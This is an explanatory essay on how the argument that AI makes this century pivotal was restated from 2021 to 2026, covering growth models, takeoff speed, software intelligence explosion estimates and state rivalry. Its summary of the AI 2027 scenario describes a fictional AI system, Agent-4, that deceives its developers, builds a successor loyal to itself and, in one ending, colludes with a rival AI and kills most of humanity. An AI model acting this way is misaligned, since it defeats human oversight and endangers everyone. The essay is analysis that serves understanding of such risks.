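# How the case that AI makes this the most important century was restated, 2023 to 2026

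## The 2021 argument that this could be the most important century

The pivotal-century thesis is the claim that AI developed this century will shape the long-run future more than events of any other century. Its best-known statement is Holden Karnofsky's *"Most important century" series*, which began appearing on his blog, Cold Takes, at the end of June 2021. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities backed by good evidence, and then Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He has since joined the AI company Anthropic, a job he discusses in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. The 2021 series relied on thousands of years of economic history and forecasts spread over most of a century. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, people who hold the thesis rebuilt the case around AI that automates AI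 research, and began to give dates only a few years away. Their main opponents expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as earlier technologies did.

Karnofsky had a practical reason to write. Open Philanthropy was already making very large decisions about money and talent on the strength of this hypothesis, he explained in the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, and nobody had set out the reasoning in one place where a sceptic could attack it. His colleagues wrote long technical reports on the separate parts. The series joined the parts together for ordinary readers, and Cold Takes' overview, *The "most important century" blog post series*, gives the chain of claims:

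- The long-run future may be radically unfamiliar. With enough technology, a civilisation could spread across the galaxy and last for a very long time, and it could be wonderful, terrible or anything in between.
- AI that automates science and technology could bring that future quickly.
- AI of this kind is more likely than not to arrive this century.
- People alive now could therefore influence what follows, provided they can work out which actions help.

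Karnofsky admits that for years his main reason for doubting this picture was how wild it seemed. In the essay that opens the collected *"Most Important Century" Series* on Cold Takes, he answers that a later date would make it no less strange. Even if expansion into the galaxy takes 100,000 years, the delay is too small to see on a timeline billions of years long, and people alive today are still at the very beginning. Another view is that the expansion will never happen, perhaps because it is impossible or because humanity dies out first. Karnofsky gives such scenarios a combined probability of more than 50%, but he doesn't see how anyone could be sure of them. This argument is about an era, and he still needed a reason to expect rapid change to make the case for this particular century.

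### How AI could restart accelerating growth

The argument draws on the economics of growth. In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky imagines a machine that copies people and asks what it would do to the economy. Economists usually explain output by labour, capital (machines, energy and nearly everything else that isn't labour) and productivity, which is how much a given amount of labour and capital yields. Extra people add labour, and their ideas raise productivity.

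His toy example starts with two people living on two units of food. Each has an idea that doubles the harvest, which raises it to eight units, enough for eight people. Those eight people have eight ideas. Each of these raises the harvest by only half, but together they take it from 8 units to about 205, enough for 205 people with 205 ideas. On this account, for most of history, more resources led to more people, who had more ideas, which in turn produced more resources.

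A loop like this makes growth faster than exponential. If output Y grows at a fixed rate g, then dY/dt = gY, and every doubling takes the same time. With the loop, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, so dY/dt = aY^(1+b), where a and b are both above zero. Each doubling then takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite number of years.

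David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted a curve of this family, allowing for random shocks, to estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In his *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the median estimate is that output reaches infinity in 2047, give or take 16 years. By his figures, each doubling takes roughly two-thirds as long as the one before. Since infinite output is impossible, Karnofsky read the result as meaning that growth on the old pattern would run into physical limits within the century.

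Growth has not kept accelerating, which Karnofsky attributes to the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families over the last couple of centuries as people grew richer. Extra output stopped producing extra people. In the toy example, eight people now share the 205 units of food and still have only eight people's worth of ideas. With the feedback loop broken, growth settled at a few percent a year.

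In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky coined the name PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) for AI, whether one system or many working together, that can do everything people now do to advance science and technology. It need not match humans at anything else. Raising a scientist takes decades, but a company could copy a PASTA system as soon as it had the computers to run the copy. This could restore the link between resources and ideas, because more resources would mean more AI workers, who would produce more ideas, including ideas for better and cheaper AI workers. Karnofsky argued that the computers of 2021 had no such effect because people still had to do the parts of research that computers couldn't, and the number of people was growing slowly.

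He expected PASTA to count as transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He also warned that its makers might understand very little of its inner workings. Training by trial and error selects for results, and a system could pick up unintended objectives in the process.

The historical record is weaker evidence than the smoothness of Roodman's curve suggests. The early figures are rough population estimates multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a head. Roodman tested his model by fitting it to the data up to a given date and simulating what came next. It did badly around the industrial revolution, with actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 higher than in 90% of the simulated paths. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues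 extended a similar curve for world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. They were joking about the date. The curve had fitted the past well, but population growth began to slow within a decade.

Others read the same history as a few separate regimes (foraging, farming, industry), each with its own growth rate. Karnofsky addressed this objection in *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes. He cited a 2000 paper in which the economist Robin Hanson modelled such regimes and still found that a new one could begin within a century, with the economy doubling every two weeks or less. Three regimes give only two transitions to extrapolate from. Karnofsky conceded that this reading would somewhat weaken his case, but he thought it would survive.

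It survives because economic theory also supports the loop. The fullest treatment in 2021 was Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* Davidson defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year. He grants that income per person in the most advanced economies has grown at about 2% a year since 1900 with no sign of speeding up, but finds that models in which ideas drive growth allow explosive growth once AI can supply the ideas.

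In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) put the argument in terms of returns to scale. Doubling the number of workers and machines roughly doubles output, and improving the technology as well more than doubles it. If AI makes workers something an economy can build, like machines, then output can be reinvested to increase every input, and growth reinforces itself. They also considered nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks.

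The loop depends on two conditions. First, the supply of researchers, human or artificial, has to grow faster than new ideas become harder to find. Second, automation has to be close to complete, since any step that still needs a person can hold up the rest. Most growth models produce explosive growth when AI fully automates both research and the production of goods. Karnofsky thought that automating research alone would be enough, but he listed "full automation" among the weak points of the series and accepted that he should have said more about it.

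### Why growth of a few percent a year cannot last

Karnofsky argues in *This Can't Go On* that the economy can't keep growing indefinitely as it has, contrary to what someone who doubts the loop might expect. At 2% a year, the economy would double about every 35 years and be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. The galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time, even at the speed of light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

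Karnofsky addressed the objection on Cold Takes that wealth can grow without more matter, since people can value better things and not just more of them. He calculated that after around 10,000 years of growth, there would have to be, for every atom in the galaxy, someone whose year was about 20 billion times better than a perfect year. He found this very hard to believe, though he didn't call it impossible.

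So growth must at some point slow down, collapse, or speed up until it reaches the limits. An economy that doubled every year could keep going for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month for about 20. This arithmetic weakens the common objection that steady growth is the normal state of the world and that anyone who predicts a break from it must meet a very high standard of proof. It doesn't show which outcome to expect, or when. An economy could grow at 2% for another thousand years without reaching the limit set by the number of atoms.

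### When such AI might arrive

Karnofsky gave the most weight to a forecast that Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, made with the "biological anchors" method, and he summarised it in *Forecasting transformative AI*. The method is based on the cost of compute, the computing power that developers use to train models, run them and carry out experiments. In training, a neural network tries a task over and over, and its internal connections are adjusted after each try, so the cost depends on the size of the network and the length of each try. Cotra based her estimate of size on the human brain, which has about 100 trillion connections between neurons. GPT-3, one of the largest AI models of the time, had 175 billion adjustable numbers in the corresponding role. Cotra assumed a network ten times the size of the brain, in case artificial networks are less efficient, and considered tasks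 on which a single try might take days, weeks or months of thinking. In 2021 that training would have cost something like a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. But compute was getting cheaper and AI budgets were growing, and Cotra's forecast is the date when the falling cost meets the rising budget. Technical reviewers argued most about the length of a try. The method also relies on the assumption that once developers can afford the compute, the AI will probably follow. Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he heard, and explained in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that he used the method to put limits on the date.

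He set it beside other approaches in *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky's survey of the arguments:

| Approach | By 2036 | Around mid-century | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% by 2060 | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| Past effort and lack of success only | 8% | 13% by 2060 | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own estimate | over 10% | about 50% by 2060 | about two in three |

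The row on past effort is based only on how long people had tried to build transformative AI, how much they had put into it, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. It leaves out any evidence about brains or compute prices, but still gives a 20% chance by 2100. The survey is less reliable than its round numbers make it look, because researchers who were asked a slightly different question gave much later dates. Karnofsky also doubted that the researchers had thought hard about the matter. No field of AI forecasting existed that could have produced a consensus, and he argued that waiting for one could mean waiting too long.

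### What "most important" meant, and why there was no programme

Karnofsky used the phrase in two senses, which he distinguished in the Cold Takes post *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*. In the more modest sense, this is the century in which humans as we know them stop being the main force in world events, and so the best chance humans will get to shape what comes after. Their successors might be AI systems with goals of their own, or "digital people", software copies of human minds. He put the chance of this at 50% or more if something like PASTA arrives this century. In the more ambitious sense, the century would be the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy, because whoever ends up in control could fix their values in place for billions of years, an outcome called lock-in. He gave that at least a 25% chance, again assuming PASTA. Multiplied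 by his two-in-three chance of transformative AI by 2100, these figures come to about one in three and one in six. He meant them as rough indications, and said he had chosen the phrase largely as a wake-up call.

Karnofsky had little advice for readers who accepted this argument, and Cold Takes' *How to make the best of the most important century?* explains why. People who mainly fear that someone will build dangerous AI in a hurry want to slow down and get governments to cooperate, while those who mainly fear that the wrong country or company will get there first want to speed up the right one. The measures one group favours can look harmful to the other. Karnofsky leaned towards caution and worried that competition would win out by default, because beating a rival is more exciting and more lucrative than avoiding a shared accident.

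Choosing between them depends heavily on how hard it is to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and specialists disagreed widely about that. In an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, estimates of the chance that failure to do this would drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%. Karnofsky recommended a few things he thought would help in any case, such as technical safety research and work on the open strategic questions, but he wrote that even $1 trillion would not settle the matter.

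That is why the series ended in September 2021 with *Call to Vigilance*. In it, Karnofsky asked readers who were convinced to take whatever safe steps they could and prepare to act later, by learning about AI or moving into relevant work, rather than quickly "do something" and move on. He was advising people who thought they probably had decades.

### From ChatGPT to coding agents

Little more than a year later, on November 30, 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought a language model to the general public. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Through this training, it becomes able to answer questions, write prose and produce code. A stronger model, GPT-4, followed in March 2023. Karnofsky had compared GPT-3 to a person who spends no more than a second of thought on each word, and the early chatbots still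 worked much like that, writing out their answers without a separate step for reasoning.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, which is a language model trained further to work through a long series of steps before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, in January 2025. That year companies also began to sell agents widely. These are models that use tools such as a file editor, a command line or a web browser to carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Programmers were the first to adopt them, using products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. By late 2025 a programmer could describe a bug or a new feature and leave the agent to find the right files, change the code, run the tests and fix what failed. Engineers at the companies that build AI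 models spend much of their time on this kind of work.

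## Automated AI research as the new core of the argument

If AI systems can design, test and train other AI systems well enough, each model can help build the next. In the restated argument, this loop begins a decisive period once AI takes over that work, and the prediction does not depend on extrapolating from economic history. Automated AI research also requires less of AI than Karnofsky's PASTA did. The AI has to write code, choose experiments, run them on its owner's computers and interpret the results. Automating medicine, robotics and other fields can come later, once that research has produced far more capable systems.

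In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would certainly follow. "Intelligence explosion" now means rapidly accelerating AI progress caused by AI improving AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, are among the co-authors, as are staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They consider it possible, though far from certain, that this automation would compress years of progress into months. They concentrate on software (algorithms, training data and code) because a company can use better software almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

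### Davidson's model of takeoff

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy measured takeoff speed over the period just before AI reaches roughly human level, though the term usually refers to the speed of progress afterwards. The period starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year if they tried. At the starting point, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

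Davidson built on Cotra's biological anchors. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve and chips would get cheaper steadily. Davidson made both depend on the amount of research going into them, and had AI do a growing share of that research. His unit is effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. An algorithm that halves the computing a task needs counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

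Davidson guessed that training AI to do all cognitive tasks would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do 20% of them, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. He then simulated how long developers would take to cross that gap. With only human investment included, a simple version of the model gave 8 years and a more careful one gave 12. Adding AI's help with research and the wider economy reduced the time to about 5 years. When he ran the model many times with inputs drawn from his ranges of uncertainty, the median was about 3 years, with a tenth of the runs taking less than 0.8 years and a tenth more than 12.5.

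Automation speeds up research well before every task is automated. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post on the main lessons of this research, Davidson estimated that by the starting point AI would have automated 20% to 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research and would be speeding it up by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. The speed-up grows sharply as automation nears completion. Suppose machines do their share of the tasks almost instantly and people move to the rest. Automating half the tasks then doubles the pace, automating 90% raises it tenfold, and automating 99% raises it a hundredfold. If 10% of the tasks can't be automated, the speed-up stays at tenfold.

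Davidson thought AI would go from matching human professionals at essentially every cognitive task to far surpassing them in less than a year. AI that matched professionals would multiply the effort going into software more than tenfold, and software was already doubling in efficiency roughly once a year. His changes to Cotra's method also brought the median date for human-level AI forward from 2053 to 2043, under the same assumptions about how much compute the training would need.

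The model's results depend heavily on the 10,000-fold gap, and the evidence for it is thin. A human brain has only about three times as many connections as a chimpanzee's. If chimpanzees couldn't do a fifth of human cognitive tasks even after training, crossing the whole gap might require a model only three times as large, trained with about ten times the compute. On the other hand, AI might reach 20% by using strengths such as memory and tireless attention, which may not help much with the rest. Davidson pointed out that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, with methods that came nowhere near automating the remainder. He put the chance of a takeoff longer than five years at about 40%, and said that his probabilities were still changing.

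He also separated what AI could do from what people would let it do. If AI had the goals its developers intended, he expected its use to spread from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95% over around ten years, slowed by ordinary delays, resistance from workers and justified caution. He expected much shorter delays inside AI research, where regulators have less say and companies have strong reasons to use their best systems internally. A company's AI could therefore be speeding up its research while the rest of the economy looked much the same.

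### When the loop speeds up

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* in 2025. In it, Daniel Eth and Davidson asked what would happen if AI automated all AI research and the stock of chips then stayed fixed. They assumed this, though companies would in practice keep buying chips, to test whether software improvements alone could sustain the loop.

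Proponents expected AI progress to jump as soon as AI systems could do AI research. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running it, so the chips that trained one in 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies afterwards, and many millions within a few years. With that many capable researchers, software efficiency, which had been doubling about every six months, might double every month or two. The first such systems could be much less impressive, however. If each copy needed thousands of seconds of processing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

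Eth and Davidson use a toy model to explain the separate question of whether progress would keep accelerating after the jump. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, it takes the two researchers three months. The one after that needs 18 papers and takes four researchers four and a half months. Progress slows because the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, while the number of researchers only doubles. If the number of papers needed instead grows by half each time, the second doubling needs three papers and takes two researchers a month and a half. Each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and in the model efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

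The general condition takes a few lines of algebra. Let S be the quality of the software, on a scale where doubling S lets the same chips do twice as much research, and let R be the research effort. With suitable units, the growth rate of S is

(dS/dt) / S = R^λ × S^(−β)

Here λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate effort or have to wait for results. β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. While people do the research, R depends on hiring, and if R stays level, the factor S^(−β) slows growth as the easy ideas run out. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to S. Substituting S for R gives a growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β), which rises with S if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write the ratio λ/β as r, so progress accelerates if r is above 1.

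Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The table shows two illustrative cases, both with λ = 0.6 and a first doubling of six months.

| | β = 0.4, so r = 1.5 | β = 0.8, so r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | about 0.87 times | about 1.15 times |
| First ten doublings, about a thousandfold | 35 months | 121 months |
| Next ten doublings | 9 months | about 40 years |
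| Unbounded growth | after about 46 months | never |

The two cases differ only in β and look much alike for the first year or so. Real software can't improve without limit on fixed chips, so r must eventually fall below 1. The practical question is how much software improves before then. Eth and Davidson saw no reason why the limit should lie just above human ability. Human brains are presumably just the first on Earth to become good enough for science, and there is no reason to think evolution produced the best possible design.

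Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. In one of their examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for about a thirtyfold improvement in under a year. With an r of 3, those four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Both examples in effect set λ at 1, which assumes that extra researchers never get in each other's way. With a lower λ and the same r, doubling times would lengthen or shorten more gradually.

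Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Good was therefore wrong to think the explosion follows automatically once machines can improve themselves. Their condition for an explosion is more general because it doesn't assume that research effort rises one for one with software quality. It requires a 1% improvement in algorithms to raise the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, counting every route by which it helps. In the main route, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI improves research. The strength of this route is the product of those two effects, so the loop is weak if either effect is weak. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides the contribution of better AI differently, into getting more research out of each unit of compute and shrinking the share of tasks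 that only people can do. The toy model has only the first effect, because it starts from complete automation.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson relied mainly on figures from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. The central estimate for computer vision was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

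These figures cover efficiency and leave out most improvements in AI's capabilities. Eth and Davidson raised their estimate to between 1 and 4 to include those improvements and techniques applied after the main training. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power and the software-only scenario assumes no such growth. Each adjustment is a judgement that changes the estimate by a factor of about two, which is large compared with the gap between most of the estimates and 1.

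Epoch's later figures for language models didn't settle the matter. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort and got central estimates above 1 for computer vision, game-playing AI and language models. For language models the whole 90% range lay above 1, but the uncertainties were very large, and the estimates for the three fields taken together fell on both sides of 1. They explain that counting papers in one field can mislead because it misses relevant work in other fields. Language models, for example, use "residual connections", which owe a great deal to computer vision.

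They also estimated r a second way, from OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. Efficiency grew at a continuous rate of about 1.1 a year, compute spending at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, these figures give an r of about 0.96. Ho and Whitfill noted that if compute matters that much and its supply is fixed, every estimate is effectively divided by three, which puts them all below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, likewise found that the answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models.

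Chan and colleagues cite the paper-based estimates of r, which run from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. They acknowledge that little data supports this. The model also extrapolates a long way, since it comes from economies where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, and here the workforce might grow a hundredfold in months. Under the model, infinitely many researchers could even produce infinite progress in five minutes. On these estimates, r could easily be above or below 1, and the case for a software-only explosion is a plausible bet that it is above.

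### A century in a decade

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that history could speed up even without an accelerating software feedback loop, which they gave roughly even odds. Their main claim is that once AI can do nearly all the thinking that goes into research, the world will probably make a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less.

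MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the growth of human and AI research effort. Human effort grows by about 4% a year. For AI, the compute available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, largely because of better software. Multiplied together, these trends allow about 25 times as many AI workers of a given ability each year. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes only a small share, but it dominates the total once AI contributes about as much as people do.

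They then estimate how much research it would take to make a century of progress in a decade. Ideas get harder to find and parallel work overlaps, so ten times the progress takes far more than ten times the effort. In their model, total effort would have to rise about 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year.

In their conservative scenario, there is no software loop, electricity limits have stopped training runs from growing, and the other trends have slowed by about 30%. AI research effort still grows about fivefold a year after it matches human research effort, or about ten million-fold over a decade. In the model, that is enough for more than three hundred years of progress at current rates. With a strong software loop, the increase would be about a hundred trillion-fold.

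Much of science has to wait for drug trials, laboratory equipment or particle accelerators, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would slow progress. To be cautious, they raise the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold, which their conservative scenario still exceeds by a factor of a thousand. They also argue that average progress across technology is what matters, so slow fields can't hold everything back. Mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance much faster than medicine. With abundant thinking and scarce equipment, it would make sense to spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing and designing the best experiments.

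These margins are wide enough to absorb large errors in the growth rates. They offer less protection if AI doesn't match people across research, which the paper considers fairly likely to happen within ten or twenty years. Falling prices make it possible to run more copies of existing models, but if those models can't do the research, running 25 times as many each year won't help. The paper's test is also easier to pass because it averages progress over fields. A decade of astonishing progress in mathematics and ordinary progress in medicine might pass, but it would feel very different from living through the twentieth century in ten years.

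MacAskill and Moorhouse use that century to explain why speed matters. If its events were compressed into the decade after 1925, the Manhattan Project would start in October 1926, the first bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. People and institutions would deliberate no faster than before, so they would make worse decisions. The restated thesis therefore links rapid research to the long-run future through the "grand challenges" that such a decade would bring, from new weapons to AI-assisted seizures of power.

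### The story told in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, shows what the loop might look like from month to month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, that trains its models to be good at AI research above all. Each stage has a multiplier for how much faster algorithms improve than they would without AI. A multiplier of 3 means three months of ordinary algorithmic progress happen in one month. Growth in compute adds to this.

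| Date in the story | System | Multiplier | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Helps OpenBrain's researchers, mostly by writing code |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Comes close to top human experts at research engineering |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Codes better than any person; 200,000 copies do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each sped up 30 times |
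| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Beats every human at AI research; 300,000 copies think at about 50 times human speed |

In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027 and gathers its own AI researchers and chips into one national project, so OpenBrain's lead is never more than a few months. In March, a huge workforce of Agent-3 copies raises the pace of research to only four times normal, because programming is just one part of research and experiments still need computing time. The pace rises much more later, once the AI can also judge which experiments are worth running. AI 2027 estimates how many years unaided human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divides by the speed-up. At ten times the normal speed, for instance, four years of ordinary research takes about five months.

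By autumn, OpenBrain's staff can barely follow what Agent-4 is doing, and they find signs that it is deceiving them and plans to build a successor loyal to itself. In October someone leaks this to the press. A small committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, knowing that the Chinese project is close behind, and the story branches on their decision.

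- In the "race" ending, they carry on. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which serves Agent-4's goals and becomes indispensable to the American government. It makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart, and robots build a new industrial economy at great speed. In 2030 the AI releases biological weapons that kill nearly everyone.
- In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside safety researchers and confirms the deception. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains new systems that do their reasoning in readable English. With computing power that the government has gathered from other American companies, it still reaches superintelligence in 2028, this time under human control. The two countries make a deal, and the world grows fantastically rich, but a handful of people now hold most of the power.

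AI 2027 recommends neither course. Its authors chose 2027 because they then thought it the most likely single year, though their median forecasts were later, and they have changed their dates more than once since. The story is weak evidence for an explosion because its multipliers are the authors' own estimates. But it makes the claim specific enough to check, and it presents the growth models' argument as a decision that a few people make in one month, with unreliable information and a rival close behind.

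### The view that broad automation matters more

Some people who expect AI to transform the economy doubt that the transformation will start with automated research. Ege Erdil, who had argued in 2023 that AI could bring explosive growth, and Matthew Barnett made this case in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 Epoch AI essay. They argue that organised research accounts for less economic growth than most people assume, and that much of the rest comes from giving workers more and better equipment, from practice and from better management. They conclude that AI doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy would be worth more than AI doing only research.

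Erdil and Barnett also doubt that research will be among the first jobs to be automated. Besides reasoning well about hard problems, a scientist has to run long projects, deal with colleagues, use equipment and recover from surprises. AI with all those abilities could do most other jobs too, so they expect AI to have spread widely through the economy by the time it can replace researchers. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu take a similar position in the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. They expect AI to match the full range of human abilities in 2045 or later and find an intelligence explosion implausible, but they are convinced the economy will eventually double every year or two. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial stake in broad automation.

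The figures on past growth are a weak objection to the loop. They reflect the work of a slowly growing number of human researchers, while the restated argument concerns a sudden and enormous increase in the number of researchers. AI research is also easier to automate than most science, as Chan and colleagues argue. Nearly all of it happens on computers, success is often clearly measurable, and AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's. The first companies to automate it also gain an advantage over their rivals.

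Epoch raised a different objection, that a software-driven speed-up might last only until compute ran short. Davidson addresses this in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. Economists' usual formula for inputs that depend on each other implies, with one plausible setting, that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster. That is less than the fiftyfold speed-up in AI 2027, but it would still fit ten years of progress at today's pace into four months.

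The argument about skills is harder to answer. If the last tasks in AI research require the same patience and judgement as ordinary professional work, the two kinds of automation will arrive close together, and the public will see AI changing many jobs before any intelligence explosion in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues admit that nobody has good data on which research tasks will take longest to automate. By 2026 AI was writing most of the code inside the companies that build it, which fits the view that AI research is being automated ahead of other work, at least in programming. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that AI could become extremely good at optimising AI on measurable tests without improving as much at the varied work that makes up an economy. Such a feedback loop could run very fast inside a company and still have little effect outside it.

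### What changed from the 2021 version

The new version left out most of what had made Karnofsky's series seem wild. Digital people and the settlement of the galaxy had been among his reasons for thinking the century special. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the rights of digital beings and claims to resources in space as problems that rapid progress would bring sooner, so a reader can reject both and still accept the argument for a century of progress in a decade. In AI 2027, expansion into space is part of the ending. The new version also dropped the curve of world output since 10,000 BCE, so someone who thinks the industrial revolution was a one-off now has to object to something else, such as the value of r or the order in which AI learns to do different jobs.

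Much of Karnofsky's reasoning survives, including the advantage of workers that a company can copy and the danger of goals that nobody intended. When AI does the research, the equation for software becomes dS/dt = S^(1+λ−β), which has the same form as the equation for accelerating economic growth, with software in place of world output. This feedback loop can run inside a single company's data centres in months, whereas the old one ran through food, population and factories and could take centuries. The data for estimating the software loop's strength cover little more than a decade.

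## The argument recast as a contest between states

A second restatement of the pivotal-century thesis centers on rivalry between states, whereas in AI 2027 the rival close behind OpenBrain is one pressure among several. On this view, the coming years are decisive because the first state to have superhuman AI could gain a military and economic lead that no other state would ever close. The best-known statement of this view is Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page series of essays.

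Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. By the time the essays came out, he had founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), so he had a financial interest in his forecast. He uses AGI to mean AI that could do the job of an AI researcher, or almost any other job that people do remotely. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than that.

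### From trend lines to a government project

Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In the opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he estimates that training compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, roughly threefold, and that better algorithms contribute the same amount. Over the four years to the end of 2027, the two trends add up to four orders of magnitude. His best guess is five, within a range of three to six, and he thinks spending on chips might grow faster than the trend. With a gain of five orders of magnitude, a lab that had needed three months to train GPT-4 could train an equivalent model in about a minute.

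The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken about as much, and Aschenbrenner compared it to the difference between a preschooler and a bright high-school student. He reasoned that another step of that size could plausibly produce an automated AI researcher by 2027. He also expected "unhobbling", meaning changes that let models think for longer, use a computer and work alone for weeks. The unhobbling forecast has held up well. OpenAI released its first reasoning model three months later, and programmers were using agents widely the year after. The comparison with schoolchildren is weaker, because a model can pass a student's exams and still fail at work the student could do. Aschenbrenner said the error bars were large, since labs were running out of internet text to train on and progress could stall.

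He then relies on the loop in which AI improves AI. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he calculates that by 2027 a leading lab could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, compared with the few hundred it once employed. Because experiments would still need chips, he doesn't expect progress to become a million times faster. He considers a tenfold speedup a cautious estimate, and it would fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. If the last tenth of a researcher's job proves hard to automate, the speedup might not come until 2028, with superintelligence following by the end of the decade.

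*The Free World Must Prevail* illustrates the military premise with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to dig in, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligent researchers could open a gap that wide in a year or two. He thinks the leading country could even disarm a nuclear power by finding its submarines, sabotaging its launchers with tiny drones and shooting down any remaining missiles.

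He also claims that a dictator with obedient robot soldiers and police would no longer need to fear the coups or uprisings that have brought down many past dictatorships. Such a regime could lock in its rule, so a race lasting a few years might decide how people are governed for a very long time.

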